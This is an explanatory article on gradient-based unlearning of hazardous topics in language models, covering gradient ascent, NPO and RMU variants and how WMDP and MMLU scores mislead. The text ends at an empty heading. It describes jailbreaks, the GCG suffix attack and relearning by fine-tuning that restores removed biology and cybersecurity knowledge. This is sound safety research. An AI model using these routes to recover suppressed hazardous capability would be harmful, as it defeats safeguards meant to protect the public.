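# Why gradient-based unlearning in language models is incomplete: interference in updates that target a topic

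## Removing a topic from a trained model with gradient updates

Machine unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen some of its training data. In a language model, the target may be a handful of documents or a whole topic, such as hazardous biology. Most methods use gradient updates, the same small changes to the model's parameters, computed from example texts, that were used to train it. The developer reverses the direction of these updates for the unwanted material and tries to leave everything else unchanged. This usually removes the topic only partially. The model's scores on the topic fall, but a short round of further training on related text often restores them.

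### Weights, gradients and layers

A language model is a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ below. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

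The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Moving all the weights a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and that move is one training step:

new θ = θ − η · (gradient of the loss at θ)

The factor η is the learning rate. Training is slow if η is too small, while too large a value moves the weights beyond the region where the gradient accurately predicts how the loss changes. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of examples, and many use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's update based on recent gradients. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained language models on facts about 200 invented authors, using batches of 32 question-and-answer pairs and five passes through the data. Their unlearning runs used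 the same batch size and a learning rate of 0.00001.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer below. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. Each layer has two main parts. An attention block carries information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, transforms the vector at each position separately.

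Many researchers think that much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in the MLP blocks. The evidence is suggestive, but studies point to different layers. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues that describes these blocks as key-value memories, a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues that locates facts in the middle layers, and another by Dai and colleagues in which the neurons for a given fact cluster in the last layers. They interpret these findings to mean that a model retrieves a fact in the middle layers and expresses it near the end. On any of these accounts, a topic isn't stored in a single place in the weights that a developer could erase.

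### Why developers remove things after training

Some of the reasons for removing a topic are legal. Privacy law in Europe and California gives people a right to erasure, and models sometimes reproduce copyrighted text. For hazardous topics, the concern is misuse. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without dangerous knowledge is safer than one that refuses to share it, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The paper acknowledges that removal has drawbacks, above all in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and suggests keeping the original model available to vetted users.

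In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider deleting specific, identifiable personal data the most viable use of unlearning. They think removing a dangerous capability is harder, because a model may rebuild it from harmless knowledge that it keeps.

The clean solution would be to remove the unwanted text from the training data and retrain from scratch, so that the new model never sees it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that the literature treats this "exact" unlearning as the gold standard, but that it is mostly infeasible for large models. One obstacle is training time. Prenkaj and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, took 54 days to train, and each new removal request would require another full run. Retraining also requires the complete training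 set, and someone would have to find every passage in it that relates to the target.

### The two-term objective

Approximate methods start from the trained weights and work with two collections of text. The forget set represents what the model should lose. The retain set represents what should stay the same. Liu and colleagues give the common objective as a weighted sum, which training then minimises:

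L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, and the retain loss falls as the model's behaviour on the retain set improves or stays close to the original. λ weights the retain loss relative to the forget loss, so λ = 0 gives the retain set no protection. Some papers, such as *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), define the forget loss as the ordinary prediction error and subtract it, which is equivalent.

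*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists two usual choices for the retain loss. One is the prediction loss on retain text, and the other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the original model.

Because the objective is a sum, its gradient is the forget gradient plus λ times the retain gradient. Each step therefore moves the weights in a single direction determined by both terms.

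### Gradient ascent, and why it collapses

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The simplest, gradient ascent, takes the ordinary training loss and climbs it. Written as something to minimise, with p for the probability that the model gives to the original answer, the loss is

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that gradient ascent starts a new path from the trained weights and leaves most of the underlying representations intact. They reject the usual rationale that, because training lowered the loss on the unwanted text, raising that loss should roughly undo the training. Their account seems right, because the original training mixed the unwanted text with everything else, and raising one loss from the trained weights does not retrace the original path.

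A more immediate problem is that log p has no lower limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the consequences with a small classifier, where the gradient for an example is proportional to 1 − p. The gradient shrinks in normal training as p rises towards 1, but under gradient ascent p falls towards 0, so the gradient is largest on examples the model has already unlearned. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps.

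Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They observed it on TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues built from invented authors. The test is whether the unlearned model's answers are indistinguishable from those of a model never trained on the deleted authors. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest at its sixth step and then got drastically worse. With 5% or 10%, it never passed. The models ended up writing gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

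Gradient difference adds the second term of the objective: ascent on the forget set, ordinary descent on the retain set.

L_diff = −(prediction loss on the forget set) + (prediction loss on the retain set)

Maini and colleagues drew one retain example for every forget example, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to the size of the forget set. The retain term helped but did not prevent the damage. Among the four methods they tried, some models produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even with retain data in the loss. When they used gradient difference to remove 5% of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the other invented authors got sharply worse, answers about real authors worsened less, and answers about general facts barely changed. *LUME* (2025), another unlearning benchmark, adds that the protection from retain data depends on the size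 of the retain set and may not carry over to new examples.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to keep the idea of gradient ascent without the runaway. They started from a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected half. Every answer in the forget set counts as rejected. With p₀ for the probability under the original model and β for a positive constant, the loss is

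L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with a weight on each example:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the first step p equals p₀, the weight is 1, and NPO and gradient ascent make the same update. Once p has dropped to a hundredth of p₀, a β of 1 gives a weight of about 0.02, so the example barely affects the update. With β at 0.1, the weight is still about 0.77. As β goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In the same logistic model as before, the parameters drift with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO.

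In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the 10% version of TOFU, only NPO with a retain term passed the test and kept most of the model's other abilities. They also varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5. To their surprise, raising it from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and general ability. Beyond 2, the forgetting score dropped again.

The score measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one, which gives fluent wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term removes the facts. If so, the higher score with the retain term partly reflects fluency. It therefore doesn't establish that retaining helps forgetting, even up to a point, and the retain term may still slow the loss of the knowledge itself.

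The slower drift under NPO probably also weakens removal, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO on TOFU. Models can still collapse under NPO. Prenkaj and colleagues ran gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified variant of NPO on the 10% task with four newer models, and general ability ended between 0.00 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO reached a forgetting score of 0.97 with an ability score of 0.00, so the high forgetting score is not evidence of selective removal. Prenkaj and colleagues were comparing these methods, at default settings, with one of their own, so tuning may explain some of the gap between their results and those of Zhang and colleagues.

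### A topic is harder to specify than a document

TOFU is a forgiving test in one respect, because the researchers have all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from which the model learned about the invented authors. They also have enough compute to fine-tune a second model on the retained pairs alone and use it as the standard for comparison.

Knowledge of a topic from pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, on general text) has no such list of sources. For example, Liu and colleagues note that a model may have learned about Harry Potter from the novels, blog posts or news articles. The forget set is then only a sample of the target, and it need not come from the training data. Sometimes the developer has only the topic's name and must generate a forget set, which *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) considers the more practical situation. Li and colleagues built their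 forget sets from research papers for biology and from GitHub material for cybersecurity. They didn't use their test questions to build these sets, because they wanted methods that generalise from limited samples to a whole domain.

Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers use multiple-choice benchmarks. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. MMLU tests general knowledge, which researchers use to check what the model has kept. Random guessing scores 25% on either benchmark.

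Output-based forget losses have worked poorly on this kind of target. Li and colleagues tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with random labels and a KL term, on the language model Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 59.5%, still far above guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell further, from 58.5% to 45.2%. Results like this are one reason to use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which applies its forget loss to the model's internal activations instead of its answer probabilities.

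Any gradient method for removing a topic, including RMU, raises three questions. What do the weights still retain about the topic after the model stops giving the answers? How much do opposing gradients limit what each step can make the model forget? And how much loss of ability is acceptable for a given amount of forgetting?

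## How representation misdirection unlearning works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to produce the same meaningless vector at an intermediate layer for every token of text on the unwanted topic. Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still describes it as one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

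RMU grew out of an earlier method called CUT, presented in the first release of the WMDP paper. CUT steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Further tests showed that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, not because of the direction it used. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Li and colleagues therefore replaced the novice direction with a random one, kept the increased length, and got the same performance. They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing activations that are much larger than usual.

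### The loss

The developer first picks a layer, ℓ, at which to read the activations. Write h for the vector that the model under training computes at layer ℓ for one token, and h₀ for the vector that a frozen copy of the original model computes for the same token. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over forget text of ‖h − c·u‖²

The double bars stand for length, so this is the squared distance between the activation and a target, c·u. The average runs over the tokens of each passage and then over passages. The vector u has a random direction. Before training starts, the developer draws each of its entries uniformly between 0 and 1, then rescales the vector to length 1. The positive coefficient c sets the length of the target.

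Every token of every forget passage has the same target for the whole run. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes that u stays constant, because a fresh u at each step would push the same activations toward a different target each time. The direction of u is also only partly random, because none of its entries are negative. In a model with thousands of entries per activation, two independent draws of u are only about 41 degrees apart, whereas unrestricted random directions would be almost at right angles.

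The retain loss compares the two copies of the model on harmless text:

L_retain = average over retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

The full loss is L_forget + α·L_retain, where the retain weight α plays the part of λ in the general two-term objective.

Some later papers, such as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), give the loss in this form, but others restate it loosely. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe RMU as adding c·u to the frozen activation. That would be a different method, because the target h₀ + c·u still contains the original activation, which RMU's target, c·u, leaves out. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) treats h₀ + c·u as the target of a separate variant called Random Steering Vector.

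### One training step

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues read the activations at layer 7, set c to 6.5 and set α to 1200.

1. The program draws a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text. The forget text alternates between biology and cybersecurity from one step to the next, so that the model unlearns both.
2. The model under training processes the forget text up to layer 7. The program averages the squared distances between the activations and c·u.
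3. The model under training and the frozen copy both process the retain text up to layer 7. The program averages the squared distances between their activations.
4. The program adds 1200 times the retain loss to the forget loss and computes the gradient of the sum.
5. The optimiser changes the weights of the MLP blocks in layers 5, 6 and 7. Everything else in the model stays as it was, and so does the frozen copy.

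The method generally updates only layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. Li and colleagues found this sufficient, and it saves memory, which matters for larger models. They updated only the MLP blocks in these layers because they believed those blocks encode the model's knowledge.

The training runs are short. Li and colleagues tried 150, 300 and 500 updates. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) reproduced the method in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, using 500 updates, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005, and batches of four passages.

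An α of 1200 offsets a large difference in size between the two losses. If h is short compared with c, the forget loss starts near c², which is about 42. The retain loss starts at zero, and with this α, a drift of only 0.19 in the retain activations adds another 42 to the total.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain text. They had also collected harmless biology papers and programming material for this purpose, but RMU performed better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because training on closely related text tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

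### The forget gradient

The squared distance ‖h − c·u‖² is a sum with one term, (hⱼ − c·uⱼ)², for each entry j of the activation. The derivative of that term with respect to hⱼ is 2(hⱼ − c·uⱼ). Collecting the entries gives the gradient at the chosen layer:

gradient of the forget loss with respect to h = 2(h − c·u)

A step against this gradient would move the activation straight towards the target. The optimiser can change only weights, however, so the program has to carry the gradient back to them with the chain rule:

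gradient with respect to the weights = average over tokens of Jᵀ · 2(h − c·u)

J is a table of how much a small change in each weight changes each entry of h, and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Each token contributes one term to the average. The terms share a target, but their activations and tables differ, so the terms can partly cancel.

By the same reasoning, the retain term contributes 2α(h − h₀) to the gradient at layer ℓ. On the first step the two copies of the model are identical, so h equals h₀, this contribution is zero, and the update comes entirely from the forget term. The retain term begins to counteract the forget term only after the forget term has changed the retain activations, so any conflict between the two gradients has to develop during the run.

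RMU avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent because its forget loss can't go below zero and its gradient shrinks as the activation approaches the target. With c at 6.5 and a small starting activation, the gradient at layer 7 has a length of about 13. Once the activation is within 0.1 of the target, that length is at most 0.2.

The drawback is that the gradient of the forget loss shrinks to zero regardless of what the weights still encode. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 7 learn to recognise hazardous biology and overwrite the activation with c·u. The forget loss is then zero, and the forget term stops changing the model. The layers below still extract the same features, and the layers above still have the weights that turned those features into answers. A model with no trace of the topic in its weights could reach the same zero loss, so a low loss doesn't show that the knowledge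 was removed. Li and colleagues write that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it because they changed only three layers, and the LessWrong analysis likewise calls the effect on Zephyr-7B "mostly shallow".

### The original results

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models. The first three columns show percentage accuracy before and after unlearning, where chance is 25%. MT-Bench measures conversation quality, as graded by GPT-4.

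| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

(Zephyr-7B's starting scores differ slightly between versions of the paper.)

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Li and colleagues compared three of them on Zephyr-7B, and SCRUB was the best at removing biology knowledge. SCRUB trains a model to diverge from the original on forget text and to match it on retain text. It left accuracy at 43.8% on the biology questions and cut it to 51.2% on MMLU. The comparison may overstate RMU's advantage, since SCRUB is known to perform badly without most of the relevant training data.

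Overall MMLU accuracy dropped only slightly, but accuracy on subjects close to the target fell much more. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance, on the MMLU virology questions and from 65% to 45% on computer security. It fell about five points on college biology and one point on college computer science. Li and colleagues had wanted the model to keep introductory virology. They attribute the loss to the retain set, because general encyclopedia text doesn't show the model which biology to keep. Accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions, which they did not try to unlearn, stayed at 45.8%.

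They also tested whether the model still held knowledge that it didn't show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's activations on half of the questions. On the other half, it did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They then ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt so that the model complies. They tried it on just two prompts, one for each topic. GCG made the original Yi-34B comply in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, fine-tuning an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget text restored its score.

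### Why steered activations give low-confidence answers

Li and colleagues offered only an intuition for why RMU works. Dang and colleagues tried to derive the effect from the mathematics. They assume that unlearning has succeeded, so that every token in a forget passage has an activation of c·u + ε at layer ℓ, where ε is a small random error. Let g stand for all the layers above ℓ, and W for the final matrix, which turns the last activation into one score per possible next token. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. For small ε,

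logits = W·g(c·u + ε) ≈ W·g(c·u) + (a linear function of ε)

The first term is the same for every prompt on the topic, because c and u don't depend on the prompt, and the second term is noise. The upper layers therefore receive almost no information about the question. Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits become random, so the model has low confidence and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

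To test this, they gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions before and after RMU, had it generate 30 tokens for each question, and recorded the largest logit at every token. After RMU, the largest logits were lower and varied less.

The argument that the answer stops depending on the question seems sound if the assumption holds, but the step from there to low confidence is weaker. Nothing in the derivation prevents W·g(c·u) from strongly favouring one token, in which case the model would give the same wrong answer with high confidence every time. The measurement doesn't establish low confidence either, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The maximum logit can fall without changing the probabilities if all the logits fall by the same amount.

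The analysis explains why GCG failed. The attack chooses replacement tokens by following the gradient of its loss with respect to the prompt. If the activation at layer ℓ is nearly c·u for any prompt on the topic, changing a token barely affects later layers, and this gradient is close to zero. Dang and colleagues present this as robustness. But the attack would fail in the same way if the knowledge were still intact in the weights, so its failure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

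### Setting the coefficient, and the trouble with deep layers

Whether RMU works depends on c. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at layer 7 with c set to 1, 2, 5 and 10, and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and u (a similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way). The similarity rose with c, and at 5 and 10 most of the values were close to 1. Larger coefficients also lowered WMDP accuracy further, but they caused a significant drop in MMLU accuracy.

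RMU's effectiveness also depends on the chosen layer. With c fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues varied that layer from 3 to 31 and found that RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 and ineffective from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, activations on forget text started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training, and the forget loss converged. In the middle and later layers, the activations started out longer than 6.5 and kept their length, and the loss didn't converge.

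The failure may occur because RMU changes only three layers, and the layers below them have already contributed most of the activation by the middle of the model. The loss alone doesn't explain the failure, because an activation that is too long could in principle shrink towards the target.

In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues added a fixed amount of noise to the activations and measured the relative change in the output of the layers above. Deeper layers were less sensitive in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so it takes a larger disturbance to scramble their output. Both findings support the paper's recommendation of a larger c for later layers, in particular one larger than the typical length of the forget activations. Its formula for the optimal c is less convincing. The formula minimises the difference between the later layers' output on the steered activation and their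 output on the average forget activation. If that average comes from the original model, the formula selects the c that disturbs the model least.

In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues used a coefficient c of 6.5 for Zephyr-7B but 300 for Mixtral-8x7B at the same layer ℓ, and 300 for Yi-34B at layer 15. A developer therefore can't carry a coefficient over from one model to another, and must search over c and ℓ together.

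### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues responded by tying the length of the target to the activation it replaces. Adaptive RMU keeps the retain loss and changes the forget loss to

L_forget = average over forget text of ‖h − β·‖h₀‖·u‖²

The target still points along u, but its length is β times the length of the frozen model's activation on the same text. Dang and colleagues tried β at 2, 3, 5 and 10, and reported results for 5. The target is then five times as long as the original activation at any depth, so the original activation is never already too long. β also doesn't need retuning for each layer, which shortens the search, although they concede that someone still has to choose it by hand.

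Adaptive RMU improved most on RMU at the layers where RMU had failed. At layers 11 to 31, it lowered accuracy by 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity compared with RMU, while at layers 3 to 10 the reductions were 13.1% and 3.6%. At layer 7, which already suited RMU, Adaptive RMU reached 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, compared with RMU's 28.8% on both, but MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 55.0% instead of 56.8%. Larger coefficients generally lower both MMLU accuracy and accuracy on the unlearned topics, so part of the extra forgetting may simply come from a larger coefficient.

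Adaptive RMU has since become a standard baseline. For example, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses both Adaptive RMU and the original RMU as baselines and builds on them.

### Later variants

Adaptive RMU still moves every entry of the activation, whether or not that entry has much to do with the topic. Chen and colleagues tried to be more selective in December 2025. Their method, SRMU, averages the activations over a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text, giving two vectors, v_f and v_r. In its best-performing version, each entry then gets an importance score:

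importance = log(1 + v_f / (v_r + a small constant))

Dividing by the largest score scales the scores to a maximum of 1. The target for each entry is a constant times its importance times a random sign, +1 or −1. Entries that are much more active on forget text than on retain text therefore get large targets, and the others get targets near zero. On forget text, the loss pulls those other entries towards zero rather than leaving them unchanged.

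Chen and colleagues set out to address the same weakness that led Li and colleagues to use Wikitext. They ran RMU, Adaptive RMU and SRMU on Zephyr-7B with harmless biology and programming text as retain sets. The forget and retain sets had a single-word overlap of 20.8% in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity. RMU lowered the average WMDP score from 54.7% to only 44.8%, and Adaptive RMU to only 43.5%. SRMU lowered it to 37.7% and had a slightly better MMLU score, 52.5% against 51.9% and 51.2% for the other two. Nearly all of SRMU's advantage over Adaptive RMU on WMDP came from biology, where it scored 38.3% against 49.3%. Their cybersecurity scores were within a point of each other.

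Even so, 37.7% is far above chance. With Wikitext as the retain set, plain RMU reached 28.4% in the same paper and kept MMLU at 56.9%, so by these two measures a developer would do better with unrelated retain text. Related text might, however, preserve knowledge of subjects like introductory virology, which have little effect on the overall MMLU average.

Chen and colleagues also removed the components of SRMU one at a time, using Wikitext. Without the importance scores, MMLU fell from 57.1% to 51.7%. Replacing the random signs with RMU's entries between 0 and 1 changed each benchmark by less than half a point, so most of SRMU's benefit seems to come from its selectivity. But giving every entry a positive sign cut MMLU to 28.8%, which is odd because a vector like RMU's lies only about 30 degrees from the all-positive direction.

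*Forget What Comes Next* points out that RMU also destroys more information than it needs to, because sending all forget activations to one point erases every distinction between them. The paper proposes PINT, which removes only the activations' statistical dependence on the next token and so leaves other information in place. It proves that, up to constants, RMU's forget loss is an upper bound on PINT's, so collapsing the activations to a point is one way to achieve the independence that PINT aims for.

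A variant from May 2026, RMU-MCU, addresses how easily further training undoes RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this to the gradient, 2(h − c·u), which has large components along the activations' principal directions, the few directions in which they vary most. According to the paper, changes along these directions are easy to reverse. RMU-MCU therefore applies a projection, P, which strips the principal directions out of the activation before the program computes the loss:

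L_forget = average over forget text of ‖P·h − c·u‖²

With P held fixed, the gradient at the chosen layer becomes 2P(h − c·u), so it lies entirely in the minor directions. The paper notes that the resulting weight changes may still extend beyond those directions. This gradient, too, becomes zero once the projected activation matches the projected target, regardless of what the weights encode.

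## Measuring forgetting against retained capability

A low score on the unwanted topic means little without a measure of what else the model lost. A model with random weights would score about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, but it would be useless for anything else. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, each with a retain term. Gradient ascent had the best overall forgetting score. It cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.82% to 27.06%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 58.13% to 33.02%, most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing.

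### What the two benchmarks measure

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues left out anything that experts flagged as sensitive, so the questions test related knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To check this proxy, they tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on them was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is good evidence for the proxy, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

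The usual evaluation compares the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D and takes the letter with the largest logit as its answer. This always yields one of the four letters, so even a badly broken model gets about a quarter of the questions right. The format also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, not whether it can produce one. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a forget loss that directly lowers the logit of the answer token. The model stopped recalling the hazardous answers but could still pick them out of a list.

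MMLU uses the same format for 57 subjects, and it can similarly miss losses in retained capability. Among the older methods that Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B, SCRUB kept MMLU at 51.2%, while SSD, which weakens the weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text, left it at 40.7%. But on MT-Bench, which tests conversation quality, SSD scored 5.48 and SCRUB only 1.43, compared with 7.33 for the original model. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have chosen SCRUB over SSD, even though the SCRUB model could barely hold a conversation.

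### Correcting for chance

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing models, because models start at different heights above 25%. A better measure is the share of the above-chance score that unlearning removes:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

In Fang and colleagues' results, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.82% to 29.22%, which is 89% of the distance to chance (25%). MMLU accuracy fell from 58.13% to 56.90%, a loss of 3.7% of its above-chance score. On the newer Qwen3-8B, biology accuracy fell from 74.16% to 36.52%. That drop is larger in points (37.6 against 34.6) but covers only 77% of the distance to chance, because Qwen3-8B started from a higher accuracy. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 73.01% to 60.02%, a loss of 27% of its above-chance score.

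The table applies the same formula to all of Fang and colleagues' WMDP results. SimNPO is a simplified variant of NPO. KUDA is their own method, which turns activations on forget text away from their original direction and filters each update to protect the retain text.

| Model | Method | Biology: share lost | Cybersecurity: share lost | MMLU: share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 95% | 90% | 76% |
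| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 54% | 40% | 37% |
| Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 62% | 53% | 30% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 89% | 84% | 4% |
| Zephyr-7B | KUDA | 87% | 90% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 86% | 92% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KUDA | 88% | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 77% | 54% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | KUDA | 93% | 94% | 9% |

RMU did worse on Qwen3-8B than on Zephyr-7B in every column, so it did worse overall no matter how much general knowledge one would trade for a given amount of forgetting. RMU itself may not be the cause, because the settings may not have suited Qwen3-8B.

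Correcting for chance also makes small losses look larger. Fang and colleagues report that KUDA lowers Zephyr-7B's score by 1.7%, which is 0.99 points divided by the full score of 58.13. The loss is 3.0% when the 0.99 points are divided by only the part of the score above chance.

Some gaps in the table are too small to interpret. RMU and KUDA ended 0.7 points apart on biology with Zephyr-7B, or nine questions out of 1,273. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

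### When 25% is the wrong floor

The formula assumes that a model without the knowledge would score 25%. But multiple-choice questions contain clues that a model can use without knowing the subject. For example, one WMDP question is about the purpose of the "max_len" flag in LibFuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it unusual inputs. The flag sets the maximum length of a test input, which a model could work out from the name.

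Sondej and Yang suspected that such questions made their own unlearning look easier to reverse than it was. They found that the correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose again after retraining (52%), compared with 1 of the 7 other questions (14%). A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Answer length is a plausible clue, but this sample is too small to establish that it was one.

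If clues in the questions let a model without hazardous knowledge score above 25%, then 25% is the wrong target. Suppose a model with no hazardous knowledge but intact common sense would score 35% on the biology questions. Zephyr-7B's score of 29.22% after RMU would then be too low to explain by complete removal alone, which would mean that the model had also lost some of its ability to reason about the options.

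Scores below 25% are even harder to interpret. A model that knows nothing should score within sampling error of 25%, whether it guesses or always picks the same letter (as long as the correct letters are evenly spread). A score well below that would mean the model was avoiding correct answers, which requires some knowledge of them. Small dips are usually sampling error. After RMU, for example, Yi-34B scored 22.3% on the MMLU virology questions, but there are only 166 of these, so the shortfall is between four and five questions. Fang and colleagues treat any score below 25% as exactly 25%, so that a method gets no extra credit for pushing scores lower.

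Overshooting is easier to see when there is a retrained model to compare against. Fang and colleagues also ran KUDA on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and graded forgetting with an average of five measures. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, the model retrained without them scored 65 and the KUDA model scored 91. The aim in TOFU is to resemble the retrained model, so KUDA overshot by 26 points, although Fang and colleagues count any score above the retrained model's as complete removal. The KUDA model's answers had a 9% word overlap with the true ones, compared with 40% for the retrained model's. The retrained model's overlap is higher because a sensible guess about an author repeats much of the question's phrasing.

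Multiple-choice accuracy also stops measuring further forgetting once it falls to about chance. In one of Sondej and Yang's runs, accuracy had levelled off near chance while the probability of generating the hazardous answer kept falling. Two methods could therefore get the same accuracy even if one made the hazardous answer much less likely.

### Damage that an average hides

RMU's damage to Zephyr-7B looks small because MMLU is an average over 57 subjects. The falls that Li and colleagues found in virology and computer security are proportional losses of 97% and 50%, compared with about 3% for MMLU as a whole. Virology is such a small part of the benchmark that its 97% loss lowers the overall score by less than half a point.

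Larger models had the same problem. Their overall scores fell by two points or less, but Yi-34B's accuracy on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 80% to 58% on computer security and from 50.0% to 34.3% on virology.

Whether this loss counts as damage depends on where the target topic ends. WMDP has 228 questions on dual-use virology, so some loss in the neighbouring MMLU subject is probably unavoidable. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, removed all biology and health questions from MMLU before using it to measure retention. This makes sense if the target is a broad stretch of biology, but it means a method can destroy introductory virology without lowering its retention score. Li and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge, so the excluded questions would have been the most informative for their purpose. Reporting nearby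 and distant subjects separately avoids having to choose whether to exclude the nearby ones.

The retain set can also make the average look better. Wikitext's encyclopedia articles have more in common with most MMLU subjects than with laboratory biology, so RMU trains the model to preserve roughly what MMLU tests. Fang and colleagues replaced Wikitext with harmless text close to the hazardous topics and retuned RMU to roughly match the forgetting of their own method. The combined forgetting score was almost the same as with Wikitext (0.85 instead of 0.87), but MMLU accuracy was 51.85% instead of 56.90%. The share of above-chance MMLU score lost rose from 3.7% to 19%, so the measured capability loss from the same unlearning method can be small or large depending on the retain text.

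### Trade-off curves

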